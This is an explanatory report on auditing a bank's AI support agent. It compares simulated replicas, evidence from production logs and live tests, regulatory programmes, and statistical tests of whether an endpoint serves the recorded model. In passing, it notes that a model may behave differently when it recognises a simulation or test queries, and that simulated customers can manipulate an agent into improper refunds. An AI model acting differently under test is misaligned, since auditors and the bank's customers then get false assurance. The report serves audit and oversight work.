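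Snowglobe keeps data consistent within a conversation, but it runs each conversation in its own sandbox, with no shared database. A customer who obtains £90 in each of three chats would look like three unrelated customers, so the replica could not show whether a monthly limit works. The replica also leaves out delays in the payments system and any side effects a refund has there.

An auditor can test the payments system separately, using ordinary software tests that don't run the model. Separate tests cover each half of the refund process but not the connection between them.

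### Nubank's card agents

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank with many customers in Brazil, used running replicas of two support agents. The study is close to the bank's case because Nubank's agents also talk to customers and act on their accounts. Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator Nubank used, and the others work for Nubank.

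They first compared simulated conversations with real ones from Card Delivery, an agent that tracks and reissues cards. They used 4,000 real conversations to configure the simulator. Then, for each of four versions of the agent that Nubank had deployed, they simulated 250 conversations and compared them with 1,000 other real ones. They also built a simple simulator from two language models with plain prompts, one for the customer and one for the tools.

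The first check was length. The simulated customers wrote far too much, with a median of 111 words per conversation against 19 for real customers. About a quarter of real customers sent only one message, while the median simulated customer sent six.

For the second check, the researchers converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. On average, the simulated conversations were closer to the real ones about card delivery than to real conversations on other topics. This test is easy to pass, since the simple simulator passed it too, and for one version its conversations were slightly closer to the real ones than Snowglobe's. The result mainly shows that the simulated customers talked about card delivery.

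The third check matters most for an audit. Five automated judges looked for failures, such as an invalid card reissue or an unchecked customer detail, and the researchers averaged the five failure rates.

| Card Delivery version | Production | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

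Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The simple simulator's estimates were closer to the production figures for three of the four versions, but it ranked version 4, the best in production, last.

In the fourth check, seven experts read 100 conversations with version 4, 50 real and 50 simulated, without knowing which were which. They saw only the text, not the tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real conversations and 35 of the simulated ones, an accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. If people can usually spot a simulation, the model under test may be able to as well, and it may behave differently when it does.

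Alcobaça and colleagues describe the 0.74 correlation between Snowglobe's scores and production scores as high, but it rests on only four data points, one per version, however many conversations went into each. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and roughly normally distributed, four pairs would still produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, 26% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.99. The ranking is no stronger as evidence, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four versions agree with production at least as well as Snowglobe's did.

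The researchers also resampled the simulated conversations 10,000 times, and version 4 came out best in 97% of the samples. This rules out luck in the choice of conversations as the main explanation. Resampling cannot show that the simulator would rank a fifth version correctly. Nubank would need to compare many more versions to show that.

### From simulation to live customers

Nubank then used the simulator to develop Card Management, a successor that handles a wider range of requests. Before testing each change, the developers stated what it should improve and set a criterion. They ran the old and new versions against the same simulator configuration, and only a version that met the criterion could go to a live A/B test, in which some customers get one version and some the other.

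The developers wanted fewer unnecessary transfers to human staff. In simulation, the first version of Card Management made such transfers in 22.4% of conversations. The rate rose to 34.0% for each of two versions with manually revised prompts, and was 16.0% for the fifth version. The simulation thus revealed two apparent regressions before any customer used those versions.

In the live test, Card Management scored 36.69 points higher than Card Delivery on customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of detractors. The self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person, rose by 4.90 percentage points. These gains are large, but nobody knows how much of them the simulator produced, because Nubank compared two different agents and no team built a Card Management agent without the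 simulator.

The team next looked for a cheaper change, replacing the model behind the same agent. They tested 29 configurations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the existing model. However, it failed at retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The developers reduced these failures by revising the prompt before the live test. With real customers, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

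Some of the smaller findings are better evidence for running the model than these totals. The simulation revealed that one configuration of the serving software had no tool-call parser, the component that recognises a tool request in the model's output and turns it into a call. Without the parser, the agent can write a request for a tool and nothing happens. An inventory could list the right model, prompt and tools without revealing this problem, unless somebody had written a rule to check for it.

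Nemotron, one of the open-weight models, fetched the company record it needed 16% of the time with reasoning off and 94% of the time with reasoning on. Changing the numerical precision of its weights made no difference the researchers could distinguish from chance. An AIBOM might give each setting one field, and an auditor reading it could not tell which of the two mattered.

### PRISM's fixed scripts

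In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe a simpler replica for agents on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai. A language model reads the agent's requirements and writes test cases, which the agent's operators can edit. Each case has a fixed customer script, one prepared reply per tool and a list of pass criteria. The software replays the script to the agent's model at temperature 0, and another model marks the result. If a test fails, the software revises the prompt and tries again.

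The design tests whether the model follows the written procedure when customers and tools behave as expected, which Chaitanya and Gundakaram call prompt logic. In 34% of the failures before any repairs, the agent skipped a tool call, for example by going ahead without calling the authentication check. In another 28%, it skipped an intermediate step. An auditor with an inventory would find the authentication tool listed there and the instruction to use it in the prompt, and could reasonably conclude that the control existed.

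Fixed scripts are also easy to repeat. PRISM ran the full set of tests on 35 agents every day for three weeks. Of the 735 runs, 728 had no failures, and the other seven revealed problems in four agents whose prompts had previously passed. Because the script and the tool replies stay the same, a new failure suggests that the model's responses have changed, although some random variation remains even at temperature 0.

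Chaitanya and Gundakaram describe the 728 successful runs as "99% production reliability". This is misleading, because no customer took part in them. The figure is the pass rate on PRISM's own simulated tests, after the software had revised the prompts to pass those tests. It does not account for real customers who leave the script or tools that return something outside their stated format.

### Screening changes and certifying compliance

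Nubank uses its replica to decide which changes deserve a live test. Alcobaça and colleagues write that this screening does not require exact replication of production metrics, and they do not claim that the simulator can certify an agent as compliant. Screening can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in certification. Both versions of the agent face the same simulated customers, so a bias that affects them equally cancels out of the comparison. If the simulator still approves a bad change, the live test can catch it.

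A certifier compares one version with a fixed requirement, so the simulator's bias remains in the result. If a regulator allowed an average failure rate of up to 35% on Nubank's five criteria, versions 1, 3 and 4 of Card Delivery would pass in Snowglobe, but only version 4 would pass in production. Applying the same correction to every version would not help, because Snowglobe understated the failures of version 1 and overstated those of version 2.

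Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If none of 250 simulated conversations contains an improper refund, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.2%, provided the simulated customers are a fair sample of real ones. A bank with 100,000 chats a month could still have nearly 1,200 improper refunds a month.

A failure in the replica is stronger evidence than a pass. If a simulated customer talks the agent into an improper refund, the auditor has a transcript of this model, with this prompt, making the mistake. The auditor still needs to check that an odd tool reply did not cause it, but does not need to know how many real customers would try the same thing. A replica therefore seems more useful for finding weak controls than for certifying that controls are adequate.

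Some certifiers do run the agent. According to the audit firm Schellman, certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company evaluates the agent and issues the certificate, and Schellman collects separate audit evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance says assessors also gather policies and technical documentation, so the certificate rests on more than simulated conversations.

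Another option is to establish the replica's accuracy first. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a twin in which AI agents learn and practise air traffic control. The twin's developers require evidence of its fidelity before any safety case can be made for the agents. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out that evidence, which covers the twin's input data and its replays and predictions of flights. The evidence applies to one stated use, training and testing the agents. A comparable case for the bank might cover refund conversations, and it would need real ones to compare with the replica's.

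### Access, upkeep and personal data

A running replica needs the model itself. If the bank rents its model, the AI company has to provide an endpoint (a network address where the same version answers requests), and the bank pays for every simulated conversation. Once the company retires that version, nobody can repeat the old tests. A bank that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights, but must provide the hardware to run them.

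An outside auditor also depends on the bank's engineers. Snowglobe requires access to the agent's source code, and the engineers must describe each tool's output and give at least one example. The auditor would want to confirm that the copied prompt and settings match the live ones, and the hashes in an inventory would help.

The copy then needs maintenance. When the bank adds a tool or changes a tool's format, Snowglobe has to recalibrate its simulated replies before anyone can simulate the changed agent. This typically takes several hours, according to Guardrails AI's *Agent profile calibration*. At Nubank, integration took most of the engineering effort, and the tool formats, examples and authentication needed continual adjustment.

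Personal data pose the most awkward problem, because making the simulation more realistic reduces customers' privacy. Snowglobe can invent customers from just a description of the agent and its tools. But to match the topics, message lengths and tool use of real traffic, the bank has to give Guardrails AI its historical conversations. Nubank's simulated customers were six times as wordy as its real ones even after the researchers configured the simulator with 4,000 real conversations. The bank could remove names and account numbers first, but a customer's description of a disputed payment may still identify them.

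## The case for evidence from production

A bank can make its replica more realistic by supplying real conversations, but an auditor could also examine those conversations directly. The third position is that any claim about how the agent behaves must rest on what it does in production, because only the live system has the bank's actual customers, data, load and history.

Conditions in production can affect the agent in ways that the builders of a replica might not foresee. A customer might paste in half a bank statement, or be a fraudster who has practised on three other banks. An account might contain a payment that its owner already disputed by phone last week. At the end of the month, the payments search might time out, and the agent might answer without the results. On six days in March, a software update had disabled the approval step in production, but a replica would still have run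 it correctly.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make a milder version of this argument in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers. They consider pre-release tests valuable but limited, because most take place in controlled environments that lack the variety of real use, and they want monitoring to complement them. A strict supporter of the third position would give pre-release tests little weight.

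Rao and colleagues also found that monitoring is an immature practice. Workshop participants complained about a lack of standards and were often unsure what to measure. Compliance received less attention than most other topics in both the workshops and the literature, and the difficulties people raised were more about what to monitor than how to monitor it. An auditor who wants live evidence therefore has several methods to choose from but little official guidance on using them.

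### Sampling the logs

The simplest method is to read the agent's past conversations. The auditor draws a random sample from the logs, and people or a language model grade each conversation against a list of requirements. If 8 of 400 conversations contain forbidden investment advice, the best estimate of the rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 3.9%. This estimate doesn't depend on how realistic simulated customers are. Reviewing past conversations also doesn't expose customers to new mistakes.

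A plain random sample is inefficient when a failure can occur in only a few conversations. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 100,000 monthly chats lead to a refund. A sample of 400 chats would include about eight of these, so the auditor should sample refund chats separately. The auditor can test the refund limit without sampling, because a short program can add up each customer's refunds for the month and list everyone who received more than £100 without an employee's approval. If the logs are complete, this tests whether the control worked in every case, and it would also find the customer who asked three times for £90.

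Deciding whether a reply amounts to investment advice takes judgement, and for thousands of replies the bank would probably use an automated judge. The judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of replies break the rule, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the acceptable ones. It flags 5.85% of all replies, and only about 15% of the flagged replies are real failures. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

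true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In this case, (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives 0.01, the correct 1%. The denominator is the score that Luo and Gao use for Meta's judges, and if it is close to zero, the estimate is worthless. Even with a good judge, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate substantially. If the auditor thought the rate was 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise to just over 2%. To measure a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point, people would have to grade about 1,800 acceptable replies by hand.

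### Trying a new version on live traffic

Logs cover only versions that have already served customers. In shadow running, the bank sends a copy of each live input to a candidate version. The customer sees only the current version's answer, and the bank stores the candidate's answer for grading. This lets the bank test the candidate on real questions at real load without exposing customers to its mistakes.

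Shadow running works best for single answers. In a longer conversation, the customer's second message responds to the current version's reply, so shadow running cannot show how the customer would have responded to the candidate's. At Nubank, about a quarter of real customers sent only one message. For the rest, shadow running would have tested separate replies rather than whole conversations.

Tools cause a similar problem. The candidate can safely search card payments, but if it could also issue refunds, the bank might pay the same customer twice. The bank therefore has to block or simulate the refund tool, so the test, like one run in a replica, can't show what happens when the candidate uses the real tool. Shadow running also roughly doubles the computing cost, and the bank may have to send customers' messages to a second AI company.

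A limited release avoids these restrictions by letting the candidate serve a small share of customers. Engineers gradually increase the share if all goes well and switch everyone back if it doesn't. If they assign customers at random, they can also compare the two versions fairly, as Nubank did in its A/B tests.

The candidate's failures now affect real people. A small release limits the harm to customers, but the bank also learns less from it. With 1% of the traffic, the candidate would handle 1,000 chats a month. If it gives an improper refund once per 1,000 chats on average, there is a 37% chance that none will occur in a given month. After a full release, the same version would give about 100 improper refunds a month.

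### Test queries and incident reports

The bank can also send a fixed set of questions to the live endpoint every night and compare the answers with earlier ones, much as PRISM did each day in simulation. If the answers shift, statistical tests can help determine whether the endpoint still serves the same model. However, the questions cannot reveal problems on topics they do not cover, and a model that recognises them as tests may answer differently.

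Scheduled queries also solve the problem of where to send the £150 refund request. The bank can open a customer account in its own name, charge it twice for the same purchase and ask the agent for a refund. If the approval step fails, the money moves between two of the bank's own accounts, so the test can include the agent's connection to the real payments system. Management still has to agree to the test, because an employee may spend time on the case and fraud software may freeze the account. The bank should also mark the conversation as a test in its logs so that nobody later counts it as a customer's.

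Incident reports come from complaints, employees and fraud investigations. They can come from any of the bank's conversations, so they may reveal failures too rare to appear in a sample. But somebody has to notice a failure and have a reason to report it, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of failures. For example, a customer may well complain if the agent wrongly refuses them £42, but probably will not if it wrongly gives them £90.

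Reports from other companies have further gaps. Rao and colleagues note that each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria, and that one workshop participant thought incident monitoring relied too much on news coverage. The bank could still use the reports to come up with tests for its own agent.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, now has a programme for collecting live evidence, called AI Live Testing. FCA staff help firms develop, assess and deploy AI systems in real markets. The FCA says the work will include "output-driven validation", which seems to mean judging a system by its results even if nobody can fully explain how it reaches them.

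The programme builds on two earlier schemes. Since 2016, the FCA's Regulatory Sandbox has let firms try new products on real customers under supervision, whether or not the products use AI. The Supercharged Sandbox is for early experiments with AI. According to *Live Updates*, a page that tracks regulation, AI Live Testing complements the Supercharged Sandbox and focuses on more mature projects. A bank might develop a support agent in the Supercharged Sandbox, then apply for live testing when the agent is nearly ready for customers.

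The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that many respondents made the same case as the third position. They warned of data drift, in which the data a model receives in use move away from its training data. They also said that a model can behave very differently in use than in validation tests, and that some weaknesses appear only in operation. These are opinions rather than measurements, and the FCA did not adopt them. Of the 67 responses, 52 came from organisations the FCA does not regulate, including consultancies and AI specialists that may have an interest in selling live tests.

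The first group of firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The uses they explored, such as complaints handling and customer engagement, are close to those of the bank's agent. A second group, which includes Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that this group's projects include agentic payments and that real customers take part in a controlled setting.

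The FCA (2026) expects this group to finish by the end of the year and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The most useful figure would be the number of problems that live tests found after earlier tests had missed them. Even that figure might not hold for an average bank, since firms had to apply for the programme and the less careful ones may not have.

### Live evidence under the EU AI Act

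The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers live evidence both before and after a system goes on the market. These rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness but probably not an agent that handles small refunds. They are still a useful model for limiting the risks of a live test.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems, to test their systems in real-world conditions before release. One purpose of these tests is to verify that a system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must send a test plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to another six.

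Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. The provider must be able to reverse the system's decisions and is liable for any damage under the ordinary rules. A bank could probably recover a mistaken refund, but it could not undo an email that disclosed one customer's balance to another.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to obtain participants' informed consent in advance. This protects people but makes the evidence less representative. A fraudster is unlikely to volunteer for a supervised trial, so the results would show more about the agent's ordinary mistakes than about its resistance to deliberate manipulation.

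These testing rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had extended them shortly before to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

The current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. This post-market monitoring rule comes close to writing the third position into law, although the requirements providers must check will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

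The article leaves the method to the provider and does not specify how many conversations to sample, who should grade them or what failure rate is acceptable. The European Commission was going to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, but under the 2026 amendment it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can then adapt their plans to their own systems, but auditors may find it harder to compare results across providers.

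Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

### Objections to relying on production

The most obvious objection to gathering evidence from production is that the agent's failures harm customers. Supporters can reply that customers will meet the same failures anyway if the bank releases an agent without finding them, and that a limited release at least affects fewer people. This reply is convincing for a wrong refund, which the bank can correct. It is much weaker for leaked personal data, so the bank has good reason to look for leaks in a replica first.

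Privacy limits what auditors can read. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies cannot legally share personal data in activity logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may also block sharing. The bank's own audit team may have access that an outside auditor lacks. Some monitoring tools show only overall patterns, such as the 3% of chats that concern disputed payments, and an auditor cannot check an individual refund from such a summary. As a compromise, outside auditors could choose the sample and read it on the bank's premises after software has removed names and account numbers.

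Rare failures take a long time to appear. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in a million chats on average, there is a 30% chance that none will occur in a year at this bank. A replica that only imitates ordinary traffic does no better. In 16,000 simulated conversations, about as many as Nubank used to compare models, the chance of seeing such a mistake would be only 1.6%. But in a replica, testers can create the conditions they think would cause the mistake.

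The system may also change during the audit. Respondents to the FCA complained that suppliers continuously update large models inside their products in ways users cannot see. Auditors can handle known changes by separating the logs by version, but this leaves fewer conversations for each. If 400 sampled chats contain no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.75%. If the same chats are spread evenly over five versions, the limit for each version is 3.7%.

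The most serious limitation is that a log contains only what happened. If no customer tried a trick this year, the logs are no evidence that the agent would have resisted it. Supporters can point out that real fraudsters try things no tester would think of, and that auditors can attack the live agent through the bank's own test accounts. Many respondents to the FCA also wanted stress tests with hostile inputs. But a large campaign of attacks on the live agent would bring back the side effects that made auditors want a replica. It seems better to take real attacks from the logs, vary them in a replica and try only the most successful ones in production.

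### Why logs need an inventory

Suppose a log shows that the agent paid a £140 refund on 12 March without approval. The auditor wants to know whether the cause was the disabled approval step or a mistake in the software that calculates monthly totals, and whether the bank has since fixed the problem. To find out, the auditor needs both the conversation and the configuration at the time of the refund, including the model version, a hash of the system prompt, the sampling settings, the versions of the tools and filter, and the state of the approval step.

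Copying all this into every log entry would take a lot of space, so each entry can instead carry a short identifier that points to a record in the inventory. The inventory must then keep its old records as well as the current one. Koufos and colleagues' twin already stores each asset's state over time, so it could serve this purpose if its collectors covered the parts of the agent.

With the same identifiers, the auditor can calculate separate failure rates for each version, and engineers can see which configuration to restore when replaying a conversation in a replica. But the identifiers are only as reliable as the records behind them. For a rented model, the bank can log only the version name that the AI company returns. Faults in the company's serving software can change the answers while the name stays the same, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.

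## Does the inventory match what is running?

An auditor can rely on an inventory replica only if its records match the live agent. The two may differ because a field is empty or wrong, or because the service changed or malfunctioned after the collectors had copied everything correctly. Careful record-keeping can fix empty and wrong fields, but it helps much less with later changes and malfunctions, because nothing in the record looks wrong.

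### Missing fields

Much of the evidence on empty fields comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish and download models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected the records of 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They generated an AIBOM for each with a tool from OWASP, a foundation for software security. The tool reads what the publisher has put online, including the model card, and writes it in CycloneDX format. The researchers did not fill in missing information by hand, because they wanted to measure the gaps.

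The OWASP tool gives each AIBOM a score out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories and computes for each:

category score = (fields present / fields in the category) × weight

It then adds up the five scores and deducts a penalty for missing fields: 10% for two or three critical fields, 20% for four or more, and 5% for five or more important fields.

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Average points |
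|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

These points add up to about 57, and the mean score after penalties was 54.31. No model scored above 68.7.

The perfect result for required fields means very little, because all four fields describe the document itself: the format's name and version, and the AIBOM's serial number and version number. A tool can fill them in without any information about the model, and a file containing nothing else would still pass a CycloneDX format check.

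The fields an auditor would want are filled in much less often. About 39% of the AIBOMs listed a dataset, 17% listed any technical limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The scoring formula counts a placeholder as a field present, so even the score of 54.31 overstates how complete the AIBOMs are.

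In another respect, the score may be too harsh. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every AIBOM. It is hard to believe that none of these publishers stated an intended use, one of the main things a model card is for, so the tool probably does not extract those fields. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may affect the results. Publishers' habits clearly matter too, since technical limitations appeared for 49% of the models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, but for only 7% of those with neither.

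These figures may not apply to the bank, because Erfan and colleagues studied public repositories, many of whose publishers have no customers, and left out private and company registries. A bank can also make a complete AIBOM a condition of its contract. But a commercial supplier may have reasons to keep its training data secret, and some suppliers leave out much simpler facts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 commercial endpoints for two open-weight models. For ten of those endpoints, the supplier did not state the numerical precision at which it ran the model.

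### Wrong fields

A wrong entry is harder for an auditor to notice than an empty field because it looks like a correct one. In an SBOM, many errors come from the way the generator finds components. Some generators read the dependency file, which lists the outside libraries a program needs. That file may specify only "version 2.0 or later", so the generator has to guess which version is on the server. The file may also include libraries used only in testing and omit a library that somebody copied into the code by hand. A generator that scans the installed files doesn't have to guess versions, but it can miss a library that no longer carries its name and version.

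These errors spread to the rest of the twin. If the list gives the wrong version of a library, a search for known vulnerabilities will raise false alarms or miss real flaws. The bank's auditors can look for these errors by running two different kinds of generator on the same server and investigating every component that appears in only one list. Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence when both generators rely on the same dependency file.

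The supplier of a rented model may ignore a setting the bank requests, and no collector on the bank's side would detect this. Mei and colleagues sent 20 prompts to each of 36 endpoints at temperatures of 0 and 1, and classed six endpoints as ignoring the setting. If the bank's configuration file set the temperature to 0.5 for such an endpoint, an inventory entry of 0.5 would be correct about what the bank requested but wrong about what the supplier did. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, encountered providers that ignored an instruction to switch off the model's reasoning.

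Even the model's name may be misleading. Bruckner found that one company's own-brand flagship model gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model, made by Alibaba. This does not prove that the weights are the same, but if they are, every AIBOM that copied the producer's name from the sales page names the wrong producer, and a search for systems affected by a flaw in Qwen would miss the systems those AIBOMs describe.

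### Comparing an endpoint with reference weights

An auditor who suspects that an endpoint serves a different model from the one in the record can compare the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy of the recorded model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. In the basic version, the auditor sends 25 prompts to both the endpoint and the reference weights, about ten times each, and collects the first 50 tokens of every answer. Even two copies of the same model will produce different texts, because the software picks tokens at random, so the test checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance.

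Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then compute:

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If any two answers share six tokens on average, whichever set they come from, the distance is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If the endpoint's answers are more repetitive, they might share ten tokens with one another but only five with the reference answers, for a distance of 6 + 10 − 10 = 6. The auditor can check whether a distance could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recomputing it after each shuffle. If hardly any shuffle gives a distance as large as the real one, the endpoint fails the test.

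In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models in ways a provider might. They quantised some (stored the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing) and added watermarks to the output of others. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate for these changes was 77.4%. It also detected further training on computer code, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

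They then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints, about a third, failed. Each audit cost less than $1. The answers from one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that changes the output.

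Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and say they shared nothing with any provider before publication. They also released their code and a large set of answers, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

Llama endpoints from 2024 may not resemble today's, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Bruckner asked 165 models questions with one-word answers, such as a request for a random number from 1 to 100. Models' choices aren't truly random, and each model's are skewed differently, so the frequencies of the answers work as a fingerprint. In ten of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the answers differed so much that the test would classify them as coming from different models.

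The fingerprint is cheap, since the whole study cost $34.44. With all 40 combinations of question and language, its equal error rate was 7.3%, so it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. That is accurate enough to flag endpoints for a closer look. The bank could expect about 27 false alarms a year from running it nightly on a genuine endpoint.

A failed test also doesn't establish that the answers are worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between distance and accuracy on programming tasks. A failure gives an auditor good evidence that the service differs from the reference copy, but the auditor still has to find out why and whether customers are affected.

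### Honest differences in serving

A company can serve the right weights and still produce answers that differ from the reference, because it has set its own default system prompt, a limit on unlikely tokens, or a presence penalty, which lowers the chance of reusing a token already in the text. An auditor who compares the endpoint with only one reference configuration may therefore accuse an honest supplier of substituting a cheaper model.

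API-TAIL, the test that Mei and colleagues designed, allows for these differences. The auditor sends about 200 different prompts and collects one reply to each. A computer then runs the claimed model over every reply to calculate how surprising the text is, where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each reply gets a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

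If the reply came from this model at this temperature, its score z is usually close to zero. The auditor next chooses the single temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up to roughly zero. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so this step removes most of their effect. If a cheaper model answers one request in ten, individual replies still have very high scores. The auditor counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than legitimate configurations normally produce. Mei and colleagues set that threshold by running the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 configurations.

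On 26 endpoints with no known irregularities, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Mei and colleagues had no confirmed cases of cheating, so they measured detection by mixing in replies from other models. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. Their adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test caught none of the 10% substitutions it was given. The comparison depends on how they chose to adapt that test, but it suggests that a test loses much of its power when it must accept every honest way of serving a model.

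The test depended heavily on its list of honest configurations. According to an earlier study by the same team, the developer of one of the two models applies a presence penalty on its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues left penalties off the list, their test wrongly flagged that endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short replies. An auditor without inside knowledge of how companies serve models could easily make the same omission.

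API-TAIL also misses some real differences. With short replies, it almost never flagged endpoints that ran the model at four-bit precision. It was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one setting, with longer replies from the developer's own platform, it detected the old release at most 7% of the time, even when the old release answered a quarter of the requests. A supplier that forgot to upgrade some of its servers could therefore pass the test.

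If the bank's model is closed, the bank cannot use API-TAIL, which needs the weights. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones instead. This can reveal a change since the bank signed the contract, but not whether the supplier served the right model on the first day. A dishonest supplier could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The abstract of *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that avoids recognisable patterns for this reason.

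### Faults at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

A service can also differ from its record even when nobody has replaced anything. In April 2024, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere drift could happen. If that account is right, one hash for the weights and one version number for the software would be enough for an inventory to identify what is running.

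In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's log of the incident, dates the first from 5 August to 4 September. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a third-party summary of Anthropic's report, describes what went wrong:

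- **Routing.** Some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).
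- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- **Compiler.** New code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the flaw behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools.

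Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults occurred. The main warning came from users' complaints, which were confusing because the three faults overlapped.

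The problems in spring 2026 arose in Anthropic's products rather than in the servers that run the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three changes that affected Claude Code, the company's programming tool, Claude Cowork, and a kit for building agents. On 4 March, the company tried to reduce delays by lowering the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. Users found the tool less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

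On 26 March, Anthropic released code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the code kept clearing it at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had taken earlier steps. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

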